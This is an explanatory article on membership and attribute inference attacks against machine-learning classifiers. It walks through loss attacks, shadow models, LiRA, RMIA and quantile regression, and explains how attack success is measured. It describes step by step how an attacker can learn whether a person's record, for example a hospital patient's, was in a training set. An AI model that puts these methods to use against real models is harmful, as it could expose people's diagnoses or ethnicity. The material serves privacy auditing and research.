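# Membership inference and attribute inference attacks: measuring their success and what they reveal about protected groups

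## What the two attacks try to find out

Membership inference and attribute inference are two ways of learning about individual people from a machine-learning model trained on their records. A membership inference attack predicts whether a given record was in the model's training data. An attribute inference attack uses the trained model to try to find an unknown attribute of a partly known training record, such as the person's ethnicity or diagnosis. In both cases the attacker has access to the model (the "target model") but not to the training data itself. Auditors run the same attacks to test a model's privacy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe membership inference as by far the most common way to do this.

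Learning that a person's record was in a training set is often harmless, but not when everyone in the data has the same private trait. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) give the example of a model trained on the medical records of people with HIV or cancer, where confirming that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. They nonetheless doubt, on the whole, that membership inference is much of a threat in practice.

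### Why training records stand out

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort records into classes. Suppose a hospital trains one to predict a patient's procedure from their age, sex, ethnicity and reason for admission. For each record, the classifier outputs a probability for each procedure, called a confidence value, and predicts the procedure with the highest value. The loss on a record measures the classifier's error. It is usually the negative logarithm of the confidence in the true class, so a confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a confidence of 0.5 a loss of 0.69 and a confidence of 0.1 a loss of 2.3.

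Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss on the training records. The loss on records of people outside the training set falls too, because what holds for one group of patients mostly holds for another, but it usually falls less. A low loss therefore suggests that a record belongs to a member of the training set, but does not prove it, since many non-members are also easy to classify.

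Overfitting is the gap between a model's performance on its training records and its performance on new ones. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define it as the model's expected loss on fresh records from the population minus its expected loss on its training records. Others measure it in accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues, for example, count a model as not overfitted if its accuracy on training records exceeds its accuracy on new ones by at most ten percentage points, a limit they call permissive.

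Overfitting is measured as an average across records, but a model memorises individual records by fitting details that are peculiar to one person and don't apply to anyone else. Neural networks have ample capacity to do this. Carlini and colleagues cite experiments in which standard networks learned data sets with entirely random labels, which they could do only by memorising. They also cite work by Feldman and others indicating that some memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy on new data. A model that overfits little on average can therefore still have memorised a few unusual patients, who are the easiest for an attacker to find.

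### The membership game

To measure an attack, researchers set it up as a game between an attacker and a tester who controls the training data. In the version of Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, it goes like this:

1. The tester draws a sample of records at random from some population and trains the target model on it.
2. The tester picks a candidate record. With probability *p* the tester takes a member, at random, from the training sample; otherwise the tester takes a non-member from the rest of the population.
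3. The attacker receives the complete candidate record, including its true class, together with the model, the size of the training sample and the statistical distribution of the population.
4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member" and wins if the guess is right.

The number *p* is the base rate, or membership prior. In the earlier game of Yeom and colleagues, the tester flips a fair coin, so *p* is one half. Jayaraman and colleagues object that *p* is much smaller in most situations where being exposed as a member could hurt someone. For example, if the members are patients admitted to a city's hospitals with symptoms of an epidemic, the non-members are everyone else in the city.

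The two games also draw non-members differently, which can change a result. Yeom and colleagues draw them from the whole population, so a supposed non-member may by chance have been in the training sample. They did this deliberately, and *SoK*, a survey of such games by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), illustrates the reason with an extreme case. In it, half of the people in a population have identical records. That record is almost certain to be in the training sample, so if the tester excludes members from the non-member draw, it will almost never appear among the non-members. An attacker can then say "member" whenever the record appears, ignore the model, and still do far better than chance.

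The tester must also decide whose records to use as candidates. Drawing them at random measures the average risk. Salem and colleagues point out that the risk for outliers can be much higher, so an auditor who wants to measure the worst case lets the attacker choose the record. One person may have several records in the data, such as ten hospital visits. Testing all ten together is easier for the attacker than testing one.

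### The attribute game

Yeom and colleagues' second game begins the same way. The tester trains a model, flips a fair coin and draws the candidate either from the training sample or from the population. But before handing the record over, the tester removes one attribute. In the hospital example the attacker would get the patient's age, sex, reason for admission and actual procedure, with the ethnicity missing, and would win by naming it. (The general definition also covers attackers who know less than this.)

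The attacker no longer has to guess the coin flip, but it is still needed for scoring. Yeom and colleagues take the attacker's success rate on members and subtract its success rate on people drawn from the population. If the attacker names the right ethnicity for 80% of members and 78% of the others, the "attribute advantage" is two percentage points. The 78% comes from regularities in the population, such as a link between ethnicity and age or diagnosis, which would help the attacker just as much if the person's record had never been in the training set. Filling in a missing attribute from population statistics, without the model, is called imputation. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, conclude that most attribute inference attacks amount to imputation.

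An attribute attack that works better on members can be turned into a membership attack. The attacker takes a complete record, hides the ethnicity, runs the attribute attack to guess it, and answers "member" if the guess is right. This membership attack's advantage equals the attribute advantage. Yeom and colleagues found no similar result in the opposite direction, so they suggest that attribute inference may be harder than membership inference.

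### The four outcomes of a guess

Most attackers give each record a score and guess "member" when the score passes a threshold. Each guess has one of four outcomes. The following counts are invented for a test on 1,000 candidate records, 100 of which are members.

| | Attacker says "member" | Attacker says "non-member" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 42 true positives | 58 false negatives | 100 |
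| Non-members | 18 false positives | 882 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of candidates who are members, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of members the attacker flags: 42 of 100, or 42%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members the attacker flags: 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged candidates who are members: 42 of 60, or 70%.

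A false-positive rate of 2% means that the attacker wrongly accuses 2% of non-members. Here, 30% of the accusations are wrong, because there are so many more non-members than members to accuse. For someone on the list of 60, the relevant measure is precision, the share of accusations that are correct.

Testers can count attribute guesses the same way as membership guesses once they choose a value to look for. If the positive guess is "this patient is Hispanic", a true positive is a Hispanic patient whom the attacker flags, and the base rate is the share of Hispanic patients among the candidates.

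The membership advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, 40 points in the table. Yeom and colleagues used it to work out how much overfitting helps an attacker. They proved that the crudest attack, which labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, has an advantage equal to the overfitting gap in accuracy. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier that was right on 92% of new images, with a gap of 8 points, so it was right on practically all of its training images. The crude attack would flag practically every member and 92% of non-members. Its advantage would be 8 points, but being flagged would be almost no evidence of membership.

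Overfitting is therefore sufficient for some membership advantage, but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues built a rigged training algorithm that adds, for every training record, a few decoy records computed from it with secret keys. The resulting model classifies new records about as well as a normally trained one, but an attacker who holds the keys can compute the decoys for any candidate record, send them to the model and check whether the answers match. The attack worked on deep image networks. The case is contrived, since it requires a malicious supplier of training software, but it shows that a small generalization gap does not prove a model is safe.

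### What access the attacker has

An attacker with black-box access can only send records to the model and read its outputs, like a customer who uses a classifier over the internet. Some services return the full list of confidence values and others only the winning label, and the provider may limit the number of queries. An attacker with white-box access also has the weights and can inspect the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. An app that stores its model on the user's phone gives every user this kind of access. Salem and colleagues use "grey-box" for access between these two, as when an attacker knows the model's architecture or the public model from which the developers started. An attacker with black-box access may also be able to copy the model by querying it, and then inspect the copy's weights and activations.

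Besides access to the model, many attacks require data resembling the training data. A tester who supplies a lot of this data is modelling a well-informed attacker.

### Where the attacks came from

Researchers studied membership inference before they applied it to machine learning. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they could tell whether a person's DNA was in a pooled sample, and researchers went on to study such "tracing" attacks on medical data. Attribute inference also came from medicine. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, guessed patients' genetic markers using a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They called this "model inversion", a name that some later writers reserve for guesses about people in general, members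 or not. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, then applied membership inference to classifiers, including ones they had trained on Google's and Amazon's commercial services. They introduced shadow models, which the attacker trains on known data to imitate the target model and learn how outputs differ between members and non-members. Yeom and colleagues followed with the formal games, building on a first formalisation of attribute inference by Wu and colleagues in 2016. Carlini and colleagues later combined shadow models with a statistical test for each record in their Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA).

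### Protected attributes

A protected attribute is a trait to which the law gives special protection, and the people who share it form a protected group. Which traits count depends on the law. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* has nine "protected characteristics": race, sex, sexual orientation, age, disability, religion or belief, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, and pregnancy or maternity. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Both prohibitions have exceptions, such as explicit consent.

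The lists only partly overlap. Article 9 omits sex and age, which are on the British list, but it covers the genetic markers in the warfarin study, which have no entry of their own in the Equality Act. Both cover health and ethnicity, the traits at stake in most of the examples above, although the Equality Act covers health through disability.

### Guessing traits from text is a different thing

"Attribute inference" has recently also come to mean guessing people's traits from their own words. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave large language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for each writer's age, sex, income, location and other traits. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains of waiting at an intersection "for a hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make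 such turns. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses the term in this sense, and *SPARC* (2026) extends the task from written comments to transcribed speech.

The model relies on its training data here, since it must have learned somewhere what a hook turn is, but it does not need any record of the commuter. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the Reddit comments and found nothing beyond a few common web addresses and quotations. The guess would be about as good if everything the commuter ever posted were removed from the training data. The attribute game, by contrast, is designed to measure how much difference the person's own record makes.

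The same goes for guesses from names. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) used language models to classify people in the Florida and North Carolina voter files by ethnicity, with up to 84.7% accuracy. A standard statistical method that uses surname and neighbourhood reached 68.2%. This may be a serious intrusion, and it directly involves a protected attribute. But the 84.7% measures how much a name reveals about ethnicity. It doesn't show whether any of those voters' records were in a model's training data. Testing that would require a model for which some records are known to be in the training data and others are known not to be.

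## Giving each record a membership score

The attacker scores each candidate record, aiming to give members higher scores than non-members. Attacks differ mainly in how much computation the score requires. The least demanding needs one query to the target model, while the strongest usually need dozens or hundreds of extra models.

### The loss attack

The simplest score is the negative of the loss, so a low loss gives a high score. Yeom and colleagues proposed attacks of this kind, which need only the target model's output on the record and the record's true class. To choose a threshold, the attacker can compute the loss on records known to be outside the training data and find the value that only 1% of those losses fall below. The attacker then flags any record with a lower loss as a member. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues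 (2023) note that this rule has a false-positive rate of 1% by construction.

For a model that predicts a quantity, Yeom and colleagues derived the threshold from the spread of its errors. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and its errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 day for training patients and 2 days for everyone else. The two curves cross at an error of about 1.36 days. Smaller errors are more likely for members, so the attacker labels a patient a member when the error is below that threshold. Developers often publish these standard deviations along with the model. An attacker who knows only one of them can use it as the threshold, assuming the model overfits little.

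### The shadow-model classifier

Shokri and colleagues trained a second model to do the scoring. Their attack has four steps:

1. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training data and trains shadow models on it in the same way as the target, for example by uploading it to the same commercial service.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it was not trained on, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
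3. The attacker sorts the labelled outputs by true class and trains a separate attack classifier for each class.
4. To score a candidate, the attacker queries the target model and passes the full list of confidence values to the attack classifier for the candidate's class. Its output is the probability that the record is a member.

Shokri and colleagues used 10 shadow models for Texas hospital records and 100 attack classifiers, one for each possible procedure. They used 20 shadow models for shopping records and 100 for images.

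An attacker without suitable data can generate it. One method starts from a random record, changes a few attributes at a time and keeps each change that does not lower the target model's confidence in a chosen class. Once the confidence is high, the record probably resembles the real training data. This works for records with few attributes but may fail for high-resolution photographs, where there are too many possible inputs to search. Another method draws each attribute separately from published population statistics.

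The attack classifiers account for a record's class but not for the individual record, so two patients who had the same procedure get the same score if the target model outputs the same confidence values for both.

### Why one threshold does not suit every record

Carlini and colleagues showed the problem with this by training 1,024 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Each photograph was in the training data of about half the models, so they could compare its losses with and without training. Some photographs had a low loss either way. Others had a high loss unless the model had trained on them, and a few had a fairly high loss even when it had.

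Hospital records would presumably vary in the same way. A classifier will predict a delivery for almost any woman admitted in labour, whether or not her record was in the training data, so a low loss on her record is weak evidence of membership. A low loss is much stronger evidence if the patient had an unusual procedure for their age and symptoms. A single threshold ignores this difference. It can only show with confidence that records with a high loss are non-members, because training usually leaves members with a low loss.

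Carlini and colleagues found that setting a threshold for each record helped at low false-positive rates, but setting one for each class did not, even though some classes are harder than others. Sablayrolles and colleagues had set thresholds for each record in 2019, using shadow models to find a record's average loss with and without training on it and placing the threshold midway between the two. In 2021 Watson and colleagues used only the average without training on the record, which takes less compute.

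Comparing a loss with the record's average ignores how much that record's losses vary. A loss 1 below the average is unusual if the losses typically vary by 0.1, but not if they vary by 2. Ye and colleagues accounted for this by counting how many shadow models trained without the record had a loss as low as the target's. But with 256 shadow models, the smallest share they can count is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%, which is too coarse for an attacker who will accept only one false positive in a thousand.

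### LiRA step by step

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) fits curves to the shadow models' outputs instead of counting them, so it can estimate how rare an output is even when no shadow model has produced one like it. It scores each record by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what the attacker observed if the record is a member, divided by the probability if it is not. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging the records whose ratio is above a threshold finds the most members of any test with the same false-positive rate.

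Ideally the observation would be the whole trained model, but nobody can calculate the probability of a particular set of weights, so LiRA uses a single number taken from the model's output on the record. This may lose little information. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) cites an analysis by Sablayrolles and colleagues in which the best possible score depends on the model only through its loss, so white-box access to the weights would not help an attacker.

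The attack on one record goes as follows:

1. Train shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record included and half without it.
2. Ask each shadow model for its confidence *p* in the record's true class, and convert it to a logit, φ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the logits from the models trained with the record (μ_in and σ_in) and from those trained without it (μ_out and σ_out). Each pair defines a normal curve.
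4. Query the target model and convert its confidence to a logit in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.

In symbols, with N(φ; μ, σ²) for the height of a normal curve at φ, the score is

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Many implementations use its logarithm, which ranks the records in the same order:

log Λ = (φ − μ_out)² / 2σ_out² − (φ − μ_in)² / 2σ_in² + log(σ_out / σ_in)

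The attacker converts confidence values to logits because neither confidence values nor losses follow a normal curve. Confidence values cannot go below 0 or above 1, and they bunch up at the ends. Logits have no upper or lower limit (a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.999 becomes 6.9), and Carlini and colleagues found that they are close to normal. When the confidence is almost exactly 1, a computer rounds 1 − *p* badly. Adding up the confidence values of all the other classes avoids this, but the attacker must then see the full list.

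Suppose the target model's confidence is 0.99 for each of two patients, which gives a logit of about 4.6. All the standard deviations are 1, but the centres of the curves differ.

| | Centre with the record | Centre without it | Height of "with" curve at 4.6 | Height of "without" curve at 4.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 5 | 2 | 0.368 | 0.014 | about 27 |
| Patient B | 5 | 4.5 | 0.368 | 0.397 | about 0.93 |

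A logit of 4.6 is 27 times as likely if A's record was in the training data as if it was not. For B, the same logit is slightly more likely if B's record was not in the training data. The loss attack would give both patients the same score.

The ratio depends on the spread of the logits as well as their centres. If A's logits had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, with the same centres, the ratio would fall from 27 to about 1.4. The odds that A is a member also depend on the base rate, so a ratio of 27 does not by itself mean odds of 27 to 1.

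Carlini and colleagues strengthened the attack on image models by querying the model several times per picture. Developers usually train these models on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture as well as the original, so the attacker can query those copies too and fit a multivariate normal distribution to the results. Most of the gain came from adding just the mirrored copy.

### The offline version

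Training models with the record included is a nuisance for an attacker who receives new names over time, because each new batch requires new shadow models. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed an "offline" version of LiRA that uses only models trained without the record, which the attacker can prepare in advance. (They call the full version "online".) The score is then

Λ = 1 − Pr[Z > φ], where Z follows N(μ_out, σ_out²)

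The probability in this formula is the chance that a model not trained on the record would give a logit this high. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), the attacker says "member" when this probability is below the false-positive rate they accept. Patient A's logit of 4.6 is 2.6 standard deviations above the centre of 2, which happens by chance about 0.5% of the time. The attacker would therefore flag A at a false-positive rate of 1% but not at 0.1%. For patient B the chance is 46%.

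The offline score measures how surprising the output is for a non-member, but not how well it fits a member. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the offline attack found at most 20% fewer members than the online one at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri ran the published code and found offline LiRA much weaker than reported. They cite two earlier papers with the same result, one of which Shokri co-wrote. So when offline LiRA finds few members, the online version might still find many.

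### What LiRA costs

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their data sets and 64 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The same shadow models can be used to score many records, because the attacker can choose the training sets so that each record is in exactly half of them. A CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training 256 one after another takes about 26 hours.

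The curves become unreliable with fewer shadow models. Eight models, half of them trained with the record, give only four values for estimating each standard deviation. With fewer than 64 models, Carlini and colleagues got better results by keeping separate centres for each record but using one standard deviation for all members and another for all non-members.

The shadow models must also resemble the target. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack works best when the attacker guesses the architecture correctly, though a similar one does almost as well. Bertran and colleagues found that the attack weakened much more when the architectures were very different. The shadow models' training data can be separate from the target's, but the attack weakens if the data come from a different source. Copying the target's training method does not always help. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban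 (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, attacked models trained on altered copies of images. When the developers had used one method of altering the images, copying it made the attack up to five times as successful. When they had combined several, shadow models trained the same way did worse than ordinary ones, perhaps because so much randomness is hard to imitate.

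Jebreel and colleagues rate any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost, and call an attack disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target. They cite the General Data Protection Regulation, under which an assessment of disclosure risk should consider the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including cost and time. This objection is strong for very large models but weaker for a hospital classifier that trains in minutes, since 256 times a small amount of computation may still be small. It also matters less for auditors, who know how the target was trained and often have the computers that trained it.

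Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that the shadow models themselves require. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes a method by Galichin and colleagues that trains shadow models partly on the target's own outputs, so that they imitate it more closely, although training remains the main computational burden. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) proposes a pool of shadow models that share components.

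### RMIA: comparing a record with other people's

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) to work with very few shadow models, which they call reference models. If a record was not in the training data, some other record from the population took its place. RMIA therefore compares the candidate record *x* with many randomly chosen population records *z* and asks, for each, whether the target model fits *x* unusually well by comparison:

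LR(*x*, *z*) = [*p*(*x*) / *p̄*(*x*)] ÷ [*p*(*z*) / *p̄*(*z*)]

Here *p* is the target model's confidence in a record's true class and *p̄* is the shadow models' average confidence in that class. The score for *x* is the share of population records for which this ratio is at least γ, which the attacker sets to 1 or slightly higher.

For patients A and B, suppose there are just two shadow models, one trained with the patient's record and one without. If their logits are at the centres in the table, their confidence values for A are 0.993 and 0.881, which average 0.937. The target model's confidence of 0.99 is 1.06 times that average. For B the average is 0.991, so the ratio is just under 1. Whether 1.06 is high depends on the population. If 95% of other people's records have a ratio of 1.06 or less, A's score with γ = 1 is 0.95. With γ = 1, the threshold also sets the expected false-positive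 rate, so flagging scores of 0.99 and above wrongly labels about 1% of non-members as members.

RMIA needs only an average for each record, which is much easier to estimate from a few models than a standard deviation. It too has an offline version, which averages over models trained without the record and adjusts the result upwards to make up for the lack of models trained with it. The attack needs population records, but using them requires only queries. In one test, it did nearly as well with 2,500 of them as with 25,000.

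### Quantile regression: predicting the threshold

The attack by Bertran and colleagues uses no shadow models. The attacker collects records known to be outside the training data and notes the target model's score on each. The attacker then trains one new model to predict, from a record's contents, the score that only a small share α of similar non-members would exceed. That prediction is the record's threshold, and the attacker flags the record as a member if its actual score is higher. If non-members who resemble patients A and B have logits that follow the "without" curves in the table, and α is 1%, a perfect predictor would set thresholds of about 4.3 for A and 6.8 for B. A logit of 4.6 would then flag A but not B.

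The new model learns by minimising the "pinball loss", which penalises errors unequally. With α at 1%, a threshold one unit too low adds 0.99 to the loss, while a threshold one unit too high adds 0.01. The loss is therefore lowest when 1% of scores exceed the threshold. Bertran and colleagues proved that the attack then has a false-positive rate of α across the whole population. If the new model is flexible enough to adjust its thresholds separately for particular groups, the rate holds within each of those groups too.

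The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture or how its developers trained it. One attack took about 30 minutes of GPU time for CIFAR-10 and 16 hours for ImageNet. Including the search for good settings, it took 4 hours for CIFAR-10 and 128 for ImageNet. On ImageNet it found more members than LiRA did with up to eight shadow models, the most that Bertran and colleagues had the resources to train. It also beat LiRA's results with 64 models, which they read from Carlini and colleagues' published graph. It did worse than LiRA on CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with 100 classes, possibly because only 25,000 records were left to learn from.

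### When the cheaper attacks match LiRA

Zarifzadeh and colleagues claim that RMIA beats every earlier attack at any computing budget. Their evidence is strong for attacks that use little computation. With four shadow models on CIFAR-10, offline RMIA found 2.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, while online LiRA found 1.4%. With one shadow model, RMIA also beat quantile regression, including on ImageNet. With 254 shadow models, online RMIA found 4.3% and online LiRA found 3.4%, a gap about as large as the variation from one target model to another.

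Brännvall shows that RMIA with γ = 1 and LiRA are two ends of one family of attacks. All of them estimate a likelihood ratio, but they differ in how many quantities they estimate separately for each record. RMIA estimates one centre, while LiRA estimates two centres and two standard deviations. The extra estimates help only if there are enough shadow models to make them well, which is why the budget matters so much. Brännvall tested this on 12 combinations of data set and model, with between 4 and 254 shadow models. At low false-positive rates, the simpler attacks did better with 8 models and the more detailed ones with 254, and the order reversed at around 32 to 64. His own variant of LiRA blends each record's standard deviation with the overall one, giving the record's own value more weight as the number of models grows. On average it matched or beat LiRA from 16 models upwards.

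He found that LiRA leads with 254 models, which contradicts Zarifzadeh and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that he measured success at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, whereas they used 0.01% and zero. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) compares the attacks on models adapted from ones already trained on other data. RMIA's results hardly changed with the number of shadow models but never exceeded LiRA's, and both attacks levelled off at about 64 shadow models.

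Shadow models take the most computation to train when the target is a large language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They tried both attacks and chose LiRA because it was more effective. They used 128 shadow models per attack because doubling that number improved the results by only 0.2%. Their largest models are small by current standards, and few outsiders could train 128 models the size of a commercial one.

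LiRA remains the main benchmark for new attacks, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). But it assumes that the attacker has data much like the target's, which may not be true for the most sensitive records. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) considers an attacker with no examples of the class under attack, such as patients with a rare disease whose records are all confidential. Shadow models perform poorly here because they cannot learn to recognise a class missing from their training data. Quantile regression works better because the thresholds it learns from the target model's scores on other classes carry over to the unseen class.

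## Why accuracy and AUC misstate an attack's success

After scoring the candidate records, a tester needs to measure how well the scores separate members from non-members. Many early papers reported accuracy or the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Both can be fairly high even when the attack cannot identify a single member with confidence.

### What each number averages over

Plain accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, and it depends on the mix of candidates. In the invented test on 1,000 candidates, the attacker was right about 42 members and 882 non-members, an accuracy of 92.4%. Calling all 1,000 people non-members would have been right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving members and non-members equal weight:

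balanced accuracy = (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

For the same attacker this is (42% + 98%) / 2, or 70%. Guessing at random gives 50%.

Yeom and colleagues define membership advantage as twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so this attacker's advantage of 40 points gives the same information as its balanced accuracy. Both measures average over all the candidates and describe the attack at a single threshold.

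The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds. The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the tester relaxes the threshold from one where the attack flags nobody to one where it flags everyone. The AUC is the average true-positive rate across all false-positive rates. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

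### Two attacks with the same accuracy

Carlini and colleagues explain the weakness of these averages with two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any person.

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on 100,000 people, half of them members of the training data. Attack A establishes for certain whether 100 particular people are members and guesses correctly for about half of the other 99,900, which makes 50,050 correct answers. Attack B also gives 50,050 correct answers, so the two have the same balanced accuracy and the same membership advantage, a tenth of a percentage point. But attack B exposes nobody, because when it labels someone a member, the chance that this is true rises only from 50% to 50.05%.

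The AUC does not show the difference either. Attack A has an AUC of about 0.501 (Carlini and colleagues put it at roughly 51%, which is slightly too high), so by that measure it looks much worse than the loss attack.

They also object that balanced accuracy gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. Someone trying to extract training data from a model loses little by missing a member, but each false positive adds a fake record to the extracted data.

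### How the loss attack does on its surest guesses

To see whether this matters in practice, Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on their CIFAR-10 classifier, which labeled 92% of new images correctly. They had trained it on 25,000 photographs and held out another 25,000 as non-members. The attack had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, which sounds worrying for privacy.

They then looked only at the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, about 500 pictures, which the attack rates most likely to be members. Only 48% of them were members, slightly worse than random guessing. Of the 1% with the highest losses, all were non-members. The attack therefore gets its 60% largely by identifying non-members. An attack that was instead confident about members and unsure about non-members would have the same balanced accuracy but be far more dangerous.

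Identifying non-members can still help an auditor. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) uses the share of non-members that the loss attack can confidently identify to predict how many members LiRA would find in the same model. When the loss on unseen records is high, training has room to lower it, and LiRA detects that drop.

### False alarms that papers left out

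Rezaei and Liu (2021) complained in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that the papers they examined reported accuracy, precision and recall but never the false-positive rate, which they call the false alarm rate. They reproduced an earlier attack on three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes.

| Target model | Accuracy | Recall | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
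|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 82.6% | 86.9% | 74.0% | 38.9% |
| ResNet | 79.1% | 87.9% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| DenseNet | 87.7% | 98.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% |

The attack on the ResNet wrongly flagged almost two thirds of the non-members as members, yet its accuracy was 79%. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so there were five members for every non-member, and errors on non-members had little effect on accuracy. Calling every image a member would have been 83.3% accurate, better than the attack on either the AlexNet or the ResNet. Rezaei and Liu also found high false-positive rates when they ran two other published attacks on CIFAR-10.

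These figures describe each attack at only one threshold. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and found fewer members, but a tester needs the ROC curve to see how many of each.

### Reading the curve on logarithmic axes

On ordinary axes, false-positive rates below 0.1% take up only the first thousandth of the graph's width. The curve for an attack like A, which is useful only at those rates, therefore looks like that of random guessing. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by plotting both axes on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space, so the range from 0.001% to 0.01% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%.

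Such a graph shows the true-positive rate on the vertical axis for each tolerable false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. Random guessing flags members and non-members at the same rate, so it appears as a diagonal line. The curve's height above the diagonal shows how many times more often the attack flags a member than a non-member. If each step on the scale is a tenfold increase, one step above the diagonal means ten times as often. The loss attack's curve does not rise above the diagonal until the false-positive rate reaches about 20%.

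The left edge of the graph is less reliable because it is based on very few errors. With 25,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 25 errors, and a rate of 0.001% means 0.25. Carlini and colleagues repeated most of their attacks ten times, which gives 250,000 guesses about non-members, but a rate of 0.001% still allows only two or three errors.

### The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate

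A full curve is hard to fit in a table, so Carlini and colleagues suggest also reporting the true-positive rate at one low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They compared earlier attacks this way, using 256 shadow models for those that needed them. One of these attacks, published by Long and colleagues in 2018, looks for outliers, records unlike any others in the data, and makes confident guesses only about those. Carlini and colleagues' version of it considered only a tenth of the records.

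| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack of Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow-model classifier of Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Per-record thresholds of Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
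| Outlier attack of Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA of Carlini and colleagues | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The outlier attack has the lowest accuracy of the five on both data sets, but on CIFAR-10 it finds more members at a 0.1% false-positive rate than any other attack except LiRA. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, that rate means wrongly labeling 25 non-members as members. The outlier attack would then correctly identify about 550 members, LiRA about 2,100 and the loss attack practically none. On CIFAR-100, the loss attack classifies 78% of the photographs correctly but finds no members at this false-positive rate.

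A figure like 8.4% depends on the target model as well as the attack. Rahmani and colleagues ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 models, where it found 19.56% of members when the models were trained without altered copies of the images, and 0.18% when training combined several kinds of alteration. Random guessing would have found 0.1%.

Carlini and colleagues favour reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, citing the measure's common use in other areas of computer security. They prefer it to precision because it does not depend on the base rate, which a tester often does not know. Jebreel and colleagues describe a recent consensus in its favour, but they object that leaving out the base rate can make an attack look more reliable than it would be in use.

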